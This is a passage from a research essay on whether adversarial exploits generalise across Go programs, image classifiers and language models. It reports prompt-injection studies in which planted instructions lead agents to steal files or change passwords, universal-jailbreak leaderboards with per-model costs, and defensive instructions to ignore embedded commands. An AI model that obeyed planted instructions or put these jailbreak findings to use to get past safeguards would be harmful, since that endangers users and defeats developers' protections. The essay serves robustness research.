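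*INFUSE* lets us look for this effect because Nguyen and colleagues scored each run in two ways. A language model judged whether the planted instruction had influenced the agent's actions, and an automatic check looked for concrete results, such as a stolen file or a changed password. The table gives both figures for seven of the 19 models, and the share of jobs each model completed when not under attack.

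| Model | Jobs completed without an attack | Attack success according to the judge | Attack success according to the automatic check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 17.5% | 29.9% | 16.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17.5% | 16.8% | 7.5% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 65.0% | 8.4% | 5.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.5% | 3.2% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5 | 92.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.5% | 12.6% | 19.6% |
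| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 92.5% | 41.9% | 36.2% |

For the two weakest models, the automatic check found only about half as many successes as the judge. These models often seem to have complied with the attacker without achieving much. For GPT-5, the two figures are almost the same. The small Llama model therefore appears more robust than GPT-5 when only concrete damage is counted, although the judge found that planted instructions influenced the Llama model slightly more often. The comparison is rough because the two methods sometimes flag different runs, as the figures for GPT-5.4 show.

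Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest attack success rate according to the judge, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating it as robust, because its runs often reached a spending limit and stopped early. The number of steps an agent takes may matter for other models too, since an agent that stops early has fewer chances to encounter the planted instruction. Models that took more steps on ordinary jobs tended to have higher attack success rates, with a correlation of about 0.5. However, attacks were no more likely to succeed in longer runs than in shorter runs by the same model, so the number of steps may not be the cause.

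Differences in capability do not fully explain the differences in attack success in the table. GPT-5-Nano completed about 70% as many ordinary jobs as GPT-5, but attacks succeeded against it only about a third as often. GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite all completed 92.5% of the jobs, but their attack success rates, as scored by the judge, ranged from 12.6% to 41.9%.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026), a study of real web pages, found that small models were the easiest to mislead. The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses and other internet records for instructions aimed at AI systems and confirmed about 15,400. Some were meant to improve a site's reputation, and others to detect AI programs or stop them from using the site's content. The researchers then asked 13 models to summarise 100 pages with different injected instructions,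 each presented in four formats.

Small open models followed the planted instruction in 4.2% of trials, medium-sized ones in 0.6% and large ones in 1.2%. Closed models, whose sizes are unknown, followed it in 0.6%. Summarising a page and obeying a short instruction on it takes much less skill than the jobs in *INFUSE*, so a small model's limited ability protects it less here.

Even so, some of the apparent resistance came from trials that ended in an error. Two of the formats kept all of the page's code, which often made the input too long for a model to process. In the longest format, the models followed the injection in only 0.2% of trials, but 25.8% of trials ended in an error. Khodayari and colleagues therefore caution that a low rate in this format doesn't necessarily indicate resistance. Across all formats, small models had errors most often, in 16.2% of trials, compared with 3.9% for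 closed models.

Leaving out the failed trials raises the rate for small models from 4.2% to 5.0% and hardly changes it for closed models. The plain-text format gives the fairest comparison because fewer than 1% of its trials ended in an error. In that format, small models followed the injection 8.0% of the time, and the rates for the other groups were between 2.4% and 3.4%.

Small models also flagged the injection less often, in 4.8% of trials compared with 25.1% for closed models. In six trials, a model produced a warning about the instruction but then followed it anyway.

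These results are good evidence that very small models are vulnerable to simple attacks that larger ones resist. They are much weaker evidence about skilled attackers, because the website owners had not adapted their instructions to these 13 models. Each size group also contained only two to five models, which differed in their training as well as their size. Medium-sized models did slightly better than large ones, which suggests that any benefit from size stops at around medium size.

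### What added safeguards buy

A company that offers a model over the internet can screen requests and answers, monitor the model's reasoning, and look for warning signs in its internal activity. In July 2026, FAR.AI measured how well these defences worked together in flagship models from four companies.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) looked for universal jailbreaks, which they defined as methods that get a model to comply with at least 75% of harmful requests in one subject area. The areas were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. They tested 1,000 randomly assembled methods and 500 that an experienced attacker chose. They also estimated how much someone with their tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak by random search.

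| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random methods | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The last two costs, from FAR.AI's announcement *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), are lower limits. When 1,000 random methods all fail, up to about 0.4% of the untried methods could still work, though possibly none would. The dollar figures are useful for comparing models, but an attacker without FAR.AI's tools would face different costs.

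Timm and colleagues used only fixed attacks, although adaptive ones can be especially effective against the best-defended models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore passed only a test of known, easily available techniques. Other models' poor results are more conclusive, because an adaptive attacker could have used the same techniques. The automatic scoring also missed nearly a quarter of the successful attacks that human reviewers found in a sample, so the true number of successful attacks may be higher.

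The leaderboard can't show how model size affects resistance to attack, because Timm and colleagues tested each company's whole system and did not vary the size of the model inside it. They attribute the best results to more than a year of work on layered defences. Anthropic introduced its screening programs with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI followed with several layers of protection in July. Nobody tested the models without these layers, so the leaderboard doesn't prove that the layers produced the best results.

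Better evidence comes from comparing how well the same company's models resist attacks on different subjects. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of the expert's methods that worked as universal jailbreaks for biological threats fell from 10 to 0. In the other four areas, the number stayed about the same or rose. A general gain in ability probably would not have helped in only one area, but new protection against biological misuse could have.

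Davies gave a similar example from the UK AI Security Institute's tests. His team needed about five hours to find a way to make one model help with biological misuse, but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Because the model was the same, capability can't explain the thirtyfold difference. Davies attributed it to extra work on a narrow group of requests.

He also compared two models released six months apart. His team broke both, the first in ten minutes with an attack that was already public, and the second in more than seven hours. These times are a rough measure because they depend on the team's skill and what it already knew, but they show that a developer can raise the effort an attack takes about fortyfold in half a year.

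A few sentences of instruction can make the same model much harder to attack. In a subset of *INFUSE* on which attacks had been especially successful, Nguyen and colleagues told five models not to follow instructions they found in files and other material. Attack success fell from 58.2% to 14.3% on average. For one of the models, Gemma-3-12B, the share of jobs completed also fell by about 17 percentage points. The attacks were not adapted to the new instructions, so a determined attacker might succeed more often.

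The software a model works through may also affect how hard it is to attack. Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded in their own test software and repeated them against the same models in Claude Code and Codex CLI, two commercial programming tools. Only 22% succeeded again. Part of that drop is probably luck, because attacks that work once often fail when repeated, even under identical conditions.

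### Figures from late 2026

Gray Swan now publishes regular results for new models. In early December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gave these figures for how often a single jailbreak attempt gets past a model's safeguards:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The two OpenAI models are closer to each other than either is to Google's. In a public competition that Gray Swan held from 16 to 27 November with 24 models, the share of attack attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

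A developer might care about reducing a success rate that already looks low, because an attacker can try many times. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 1.4% chance of success each time would have about a 76% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. At 0.3% per attempt, the chance would be 26%, and at 5.7% it would be over 99%. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from failures and companies can ban their accounts.

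The testing company Artificial Analysis launched a safety index covering 56 models on 1 December 2026. According to its *Toward a safer future* (2026), the score combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones, so a model can't do well by refusing everything. One of the index's five tests checks whether models still refuse harmful requests when attacked with common techniques.

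Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, with whatever safeguards those include, but runs open models without separate safety filters. This is realistic, because anyone who downloads an open model can leave the filters out. But it complicates any comparison between safety and intelligence, because the most capable models are mostly closed and would tend to score better on safety even if capability gave no protection.

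In December 2025, Davies reported that his team at the UK AI Security Institute had needed between about 30 minutes and about five hours to break the latest models, depending on the developer. He said there had been much less progress in protecting models whose weights attackers can download and change.

### When attackers improve too

All these tests measure a model against the attackers available at the time. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) found that when one language model tries to jailbreak another, its success depends largely on the gap in ability between them. If attackers and targets improve at the same rate, the gap stays the same, and greater capability would not necessarily make successful attacks rarer.

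A test that uses the same attackers every year would show each new model doing better, but it would not account for real attackers switching to better models of their own. Developers' safeguards on closed models don't prevent this, because attackers can download a capable open model and remove its refusals. A system that stays in use without updates would become easier to attack as attackers' models improve.

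Human attackers' abilities change slowly, so people working without AI help may find models harder to manipulate as the models become more capable. Competitions between people and models could then make the models look safer than they are. Dziemian and colleagues' participants may still have been much more capable than all 13 models. If so, differences in ability between the models would have mattered little, which could be one reason for the weak correlation.

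Developers can also use stronger attackers for defence. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained through self-play to find weaknesses before release. OpenAI said it did this partly because human testing could not keep up and its latest models had already reached the top of commonly used robustness tests. A near-perfect score on such a test mainly shows that the test has become too easy to reveal how the models would do against better attackers.

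## Do the three fields show one pattern, and what does it say about game exploits?

Greater ability, adversarial training and inference-time compute have each helped more in some fields than in others. Each cell of the table ends with the highest of the three standards set out at the start for which there is evidence. The standards are fixed budget (an attacker with an unchanged budget succeeds less often), higher cost (a successful attack takes more compute, money or attempts) and keeping pace (that cost grows as fast as the defender's spending).

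| What grows | Go | Images | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability alone | No sign of a gain. *No standard* | Helps against mild disturbances, but not against optimised attacks. *Fixed budget, for mild disturbances only* | Uneven across tasks and attacks. *Higher cost, partly because larger models take more compute to run* |
| Adversarial training | Stops known attacks, but retrained adversaries win. *Higher cost* | Large gain at first, then slow progress. *Fixed budget, and probably higher cost* | Large, rapid gain. *Higher cost* |
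| Inference-time compute | Stops some attacks, but only weakens the best ring attacks. *Higher cost, in one case* | Little gain without earlier adversarial training. *Higher cost, for adversarially trained models* | Large gain where rules are clear, little where they are ambiguous. *Higher cost* |

The Go column is based mainly on work by Wang and colleagues and by Tseng and colleagues. The image column is based on work by Debenedetti's team, by Bartoldson and colleagues and by McDonald and colleagues, and the language column on work by Howe and colleagues and by Zaremba and colleagues. The verdict on reasoning in language models assumes that attackers can't read the reasoning. Wu and colleagues found that more reasoning makes a model less robust when attackers can read it and what they want may appear in it.

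No cell reaches the keeping-pace standard, partly because evidence is missing. For image classifiers, nobody has directly measured how fast the effort needed for an attack rises with the effort put into defence. Zaremba and colleagues plotted attackers' effort against the amount of reasoning, but they did not work out whether effort had to grow as fast as reasoning. The nearest exception concerns ability alone. Howe and colleagues divided the compute needed for an attack by the compute used to pretrain the model, and found that this ratio was usually higher for larger models. But developers usually train larger models on more text, which would lower the ratio, and the Pythia models in this study were not trained that way.

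### What recurs and what does not

In all three fields, developers can defend against a fixed attack, but retrained or adapted attacks then often succeed. Training against one kind of attack also gives limited protection against others.

How much this matters varies a lot. Go adversaries went from winning no games to winning most of them after retraining, whereas the best image classifiers kept most of their robust accuracy under adapted attacks. Some defenses are also narrower than others. FAR.AI's essay, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, cites a 2019 finding that robustness to one kind of image change can reduce robustness to another, as with small pixel changes and rotations. Yet the largest adversarially trained ImageNet classifier also became more robust to a kind of change it had not trained on.

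In image recognition and language, part of the measured failure comes from doubt about the right answer. Some attacked pictures no longer fit their labels, and some rules about harmful requests are so ambiguous that people disagree about which answers break them. Go doesn't have this problem, because its rules determine whether a ring of stones has been captured.

Tseng and colleagues call a program human-robust if nobody can make it commit a game-losing blunder that a human would avoid. KataGo clearly fails this test, since people can easily learn to defend against the ring attack. The image results are less clear because, in the study by Bartoldson and colleagues, people were 25 percentage points less accurate on the attacked pictures than on the originals.

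Larger language models were also better than small ones at resisting a slightly changed version of an attack they had been trained against. No similar result is known in Go. Howe and colleagues suggest that this ability grows with scale, so a model must be larger to resist attacks that are further from its training examples. Go might show the same trend if someone varied only the size of the network.

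### Causes the fields might share

One possible shared cause is that developers train systems for average performance. A situation that comes up once in a thousand games hardly affects the average, however badly a program handles it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives a similar, general account based on shortcuts, which are rules that work on the usual test data but fail when conditions change. For example, BERT, an early language model, relied on superficial cue words. The paper attributes adversarial examples at least partly to shortcuts.

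This explains why ability alone gives so little protection against attack. It explains less well why adversarial training, which does target the worst case, still leaves weaknesses for a new attacker to find. The idea of a shortcut is also broad enough to cover failures that have little in common. Another of the paper's examples is a program that was supposed to learn Tetris but learned to pause the game so that it never lost. Pausing satisfied that program's reward, whereas KataGo was rewarded for winning and lost. The account would be more convincing if someone used it to predict an exploit that nobody had yet found.

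Another possible cause is that the attacker moves second. Developers release a fixed system, which an attacker can then study at leisure. In the nine rounds of attack and defence in Go, whichever side trained last tended to win. But makers of locks and ordinary software face the same disadvantage. Moving second explains why attackers get a chance, but not why rings in particular kept defeating KataGo, or why one successful adversary needed only 5% of KataGo's training compute.

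Training may also cover too few kinds of attack. McDonald and colleagues tested this on models that read images. They wrote an insulting sentence on a photograph of baseball players and asked each model to describe the photograph. An attacker then altered the pixels to make the model repeat the insult. The researchers had supplied a correct description as the start of the answer, so the model could resist by stopping there. In half the runs, they also told the model to ignore any text in the picture.

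They measured the attacker's loss, which is high when the model is unlikely to repeat the insult. For the model with the most adversarial training, telling it to ignore the text raised the loss after 100 attack steps from 13.5 to 21.2. For the model with no adversarial training, the loss fell from 6.4 to 2.9 with the same instruction, and the attack went on to succeed. For a model with light adversarial training, the instruction helped a little at first but hardly at all by step 300. Each figure averages only two runs, but the differences are large. Only the model whose training had included attacks of roughly this strength benefited much from the instruction.

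Of these causes, narrow coverage has the best support because it explains the results of both ordinary and adversarial training. KataGo learned to handle the rings it had seen but failed on new ones, and language models trained on texts with nonsense at the end failed when the nonsense came at the beginning. The causes can also work together. Ordinary training leaves weaknesses in rare situations, adversarial training repairs the ones it covers, and an attacker who acts after that training looks for one it missed.

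### Is self-play to blame?

The Go results could still be a special case, because KataGo learned by playing against itself and most image classifiers and language models did not. Tseng and colleagues note that the ring attack also works against Sai, Golaxy and FineArt, three more strong Go programs. Their transformer was vulnerable too, so they concluded that the common factor is either AlphaZero-style training or deep learning in general. We can learn little about other kinds of AI from the attack if the cause is the training style, but perhaps a lot if it is deep learning.

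Self-play can cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that keeps adapting to its latest version may switch from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock without ever learning to mix them. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that this problem should fade in games like Go as players improve. Their own result is a counterexample, since KataGo beats human professionals but loses to an adversary that amateurs beat.

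*GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) measured how much the training method matters in four other board games. Some programs trained by plain self-play. Others trained with a penalty for straying too far from an earlier strategy, which discourages cycling through the same strategies. The earlier strategy was either a running average of the program's past strategies or a periodic snapshot, as in DeepNash. Savcı then froze each program and trained a new opponent to beat it. The table gives the new opponent's average win rate over eight runs.

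| Game | Plain self-play | With a running average | With a periodic snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 79% | 43% | 44% |
| Othello | 94% | 55% | 67% |
| Animal Shogi | 25% | 43% | 52% |
| Hex | 93% | 92% | 89% |

In Connect Four and Othello, adding a penalty to self-play made the programs much harder to exploit, although none of them had trained on attacks. In Animal Shogi, a small relative of chess, programs trained by plain self-play improved steadily instead of cycling between strategies, and the penalty made the results worse. In Hex, none of the programs learned to play robustly. Self-play can therefore cause exploitable weaknesses, but not in every game. These programs used no search and had little training, so the results may not carry over to a program like KataGo.

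Better training methods have not removed exploits. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes programs that learned the fighting game Street Fighter by two-player methods, some of which train against a varied population of opponents. Almost all were harder to exploit than a program trained in single-player mode, but human players could still beat them fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as defending and well-timed low kicks.

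Self-play may be one way in which training ends up with narrow coverage, rather than a rival explanation. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) gives an example from STORM, a game in which players collect coins. A program earned a reward of 240 when it played with a copy of itself, but only 4.6 with a trained adversary. It had come to rely on players moving around each other clockwise. Its copies had the same habit, so self-play never exposed the weakness.

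There is also a hint that a Go program can acquire the ring weakness without playing itself. ResTNet, which mixes convolutional and transformer layers, was still vulnerable to ring positions, although Tseng and colleagues report that its training games came from humans and convolutional Go programs. But those programs had probably learned by self-play, so ResTNet may have inherited their mistakes.

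### An experiment that would separate the causes

The best test would be to train several Go programs with the same network to the same strength in different ways: one by plain self-play, one by DeepNash's method, one against a population of varied opponents, and one only on human games. The program trained on human games would probably not exceed human strength, so the others would have to stop there too. Researchers would then train a new adversary against each program and compare how much compute each adversary needed to win half its games. If only the plain self-play program could be beaten with little compute, the weakness to the ring attack would mostly come from that kind of training. If all of them took a similar amount of compute to beat, a shared cause would be more likely.

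Matching the programs for strength would not make them equally exploitable. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found that closely matched programs for the card game Legends of Code and Magic were 28 points apart against opponents trained to exploit them. The researchers trained only one opponent per program, so part of the gap could be luck.

Another experiment could test, in all three fields, whether the main problem is that training covers too few kinds of attack or that the attacker moves second. Developers would train several copies of a system on the same number of attacked examples, varying whether those examples came from two, four or eight kinds of attack, and then measure how much effort it takes to attack each copy in a new way. If coverage is the main problem, that effort should rise with the number of kinds. If moving second matters more, variety should make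 little difference, but a system that keeps learning while under attack should do much better. Similar curves in all three fields would be far better evidence of one pattern than the verdicts in the first table.

### Four claims about game exploits

People who say that exploits found in games generalise may be making any of four claims, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

They may mean only that other capable systems have exploits too, and there is little reason left to doubt that. Researchers have shown it directly many times in image and language models. Go adds a very different kind of system, and more than one team has found exploits there. Wang and colleagues report that another team exploited a private copy of AlphaZero at about the same time. That team's adversary won 90% of games when the program used no search and 65% when it used 800 visits, which made the program at least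 as strong as a top-200 professional.

Others may mean that exploits are easy to find, and Go is the weakest evidence for that among the three fields. The ring attack was easy to repeat once found, but the original adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts had used it, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before them.

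Attacks on images and text need far less compute. Attacking one picture takes a tiny fraction of the compute used to train the classifier. Howe and colleagues attacked Pythia spam filters using a millionth of the model's pretraining compute and succeeded about half the time. Adversarial training with only 0.001% of the pretraining compute reduced the success rate to below 10%. But these attacks fool the model on one picture or email at a time, while the Go adversary's strategy works in game after game.

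Repairs usually stop the exact attack, but a related one often still works. The best evidence comes from Go, where attacks using rings beat KataGo again after every repair. Language models give moderate support. Adversarial training protected them from a longer run of the same attack but not from a string in a new place, and testers still break deployed models after years of repairs. Image recognition gives weaker support because adversarial training has produced lasting gains. Even so, attackers can still spoil more than a fifth of the CIFAR-10 pictures that the best classifier would otherwise label correctly.

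The most ambitious claim, that exploits in games and elsewhere come from the same kind of failure, is probably false in detail, since image classifiers don't count liberties and KataGo doesn't read instructions. Narrow coverage could still be a common cause in a more general sense. The image experiments by McDonald and colleagues and the language results on moved strings both fit that idea, but nobody has tested it across fields.

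There is also some evidence that the fields do not all share one kind of failure. When McDonald and colleagues attacked an image model with no adversarial training, noise that left the object's shape unchanged was enough to make the model call a football a cube. To fool their most robust model, the attack had to make the ball look like a cube. Adversarial training had made that model's mistakes more like a person's. KataGo's mistakes did not change in this way, and after nine rounds of adversarial training it still lost rings that a human beginner could learn to save.

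### How selection could create a pattern

All four claims could look stronger than they are if the examples include only successful attacks. Suppose researchers attack twenty systems, break five, and publish papers only about those five. Readers would see five attacks and five successes. FAR.AI's essay lists exploits in image classifiers, language models, graph analysis, robot controllers and Go programs, and each is on the list because an attack worked. FAR.AI knew of no such system that had withstood a well-resourced attack, but that addresses the problem only if researchers publish failed attacks as readily as successful ones.

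The Go work does better than most on this point. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. They also reported that none of the several simple scripted strategies they tried worked well against the patched program. Tseng and colleagues likewise described adversaries whose training stalled. Still, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may turn out to be unusually vulnerable.

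Selection can also happen within a single study. The atari adversary's win rate was 81% or 4%, depending on how many visits KataGo used, so a writer could support different conclusions by reporting only one figure. Howe and colleagues chose a different attack strength for each task. This was sensible for comparing models of different sizes, but it makes the success rates themselves weak evidence of how vulnerable the models are.

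A list of exploits would also leave out results like Savcı's in Animal Shogi, where the new opponent won only a quarter of its games against plain self-play. To estimate how common exploits are, researchers would have to choose the systems, the attacker's budget and the definition of success in advance, and publish every result.

### How much three fields can add

Agreement between three fields is less impressive if the fields are not independent. Take the claim that highly capable AI systems generally have exploits that survive repair in some form, and suppose that someone starts out thinking it as likely to be true as false. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

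$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times r_1 \times r_2 \times r_3$$

Each field has its own *r*, which is the probability of that field's results if the claim is true divided by their probability if the claim is false. Both probabilities take into account the results already counted.

How strongly the three fields together support the claim depends on whether they are independent. The numbers in this example are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose the odds start at 1 to 1 and each field favours the claim by 3 to 1. If the fields are fully independent, the odds become 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, a probability of about 96%. If they overlap, so that the second and third favour the claim by only 1.5 to 1 once the first has been counted, the odds become 1 × 3 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 6.75 to 1, or about 87%. The remaining doubt is then more than three times as large, at 13% instead of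 4%.

The three fields overlap. Gleave and Tseng worked on both of the main Go studies and on the language study by Howe and colleagues. Bhavya Kailkhura worked on both of the image studies that fitted scaling laws and, with Bartoldson, on the study by McDonald and colleagues. Gleave introduces the problem with Carlini's talk about thousands of papers and little progress, and so do Zaremba and colleagues. The methods overlap too, since Howe and colleagues' main attack follows gradients, as image attacks do.

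Shared authorship matters less for claims about exploits, because anyone can replay an exploit. Wu and many others in the Go community confirmed the ring attack for themselves. The claim about a common kind of failure depends much more on interpretation, so it would benefit more from work by researchers who start with different ideas.

All three fields study neural networks that learn from large numbers of examples, which may limit the evidence more than shared authors do. The fields would agree even if only such networks had lasting exploits, so their agreement can't show whether AI built in other ways has them too. A result from a very different kind of system would therefore add more than another image dataset.

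### Does Go still matter if researchers can test language models directly?

The Go evidence adds almost nothing to the claim that today's language models have exploits. Testers attack these models every day and usually succeed, which shows directly that the exploits exist. The analogy to Go also introduces doubts, such as whether self-play caused the exploits in Go.

Go is most useful as evidence that a weakness can persist far beyond human strength. KataGo still lost most of its games to the original adversary when it used 10 million visits per move, far more than it needs to beat the best human players. Its weakness is therefore much harder to dismiss as immaturity than the failures of language models, which someone could argue will disappear when the models become good enough.

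Robustness should also have been easy to achieve in Go. Tseng and colleagues point out that an attacker can only make legal moves, and that a program need not trade ordinary performance for resistance to attack, because its ordinary task is to face an opponent. If great strength did not make Go programs robust, we have less reason to expect it to make systems robust in messier settings.

But this shows only that great strength does not always make a system robust. KataGo is superhuman at one game, and a system with broader abilities might detect that something was wrong where KataGo did not. FAR.AI accepts in its essay that general systems might be robust even though narrow ones are not. KataGo is also still far from perfect play, so we can't infer from its failures what would happen closer to it.

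Evidence from Go will also matter less as direct evidence from language models improves. When Wang and colleagues published their attack in 2023, language models were still worse than people at many tasks. Reasoning models have since matched human experts on various tests, so researchers can now look for the same effect in language models. They could choose tasks on which a model clearly outperforms experts and check whether an adaptive attacker can still make it fail in ways an ordinary person would notice.
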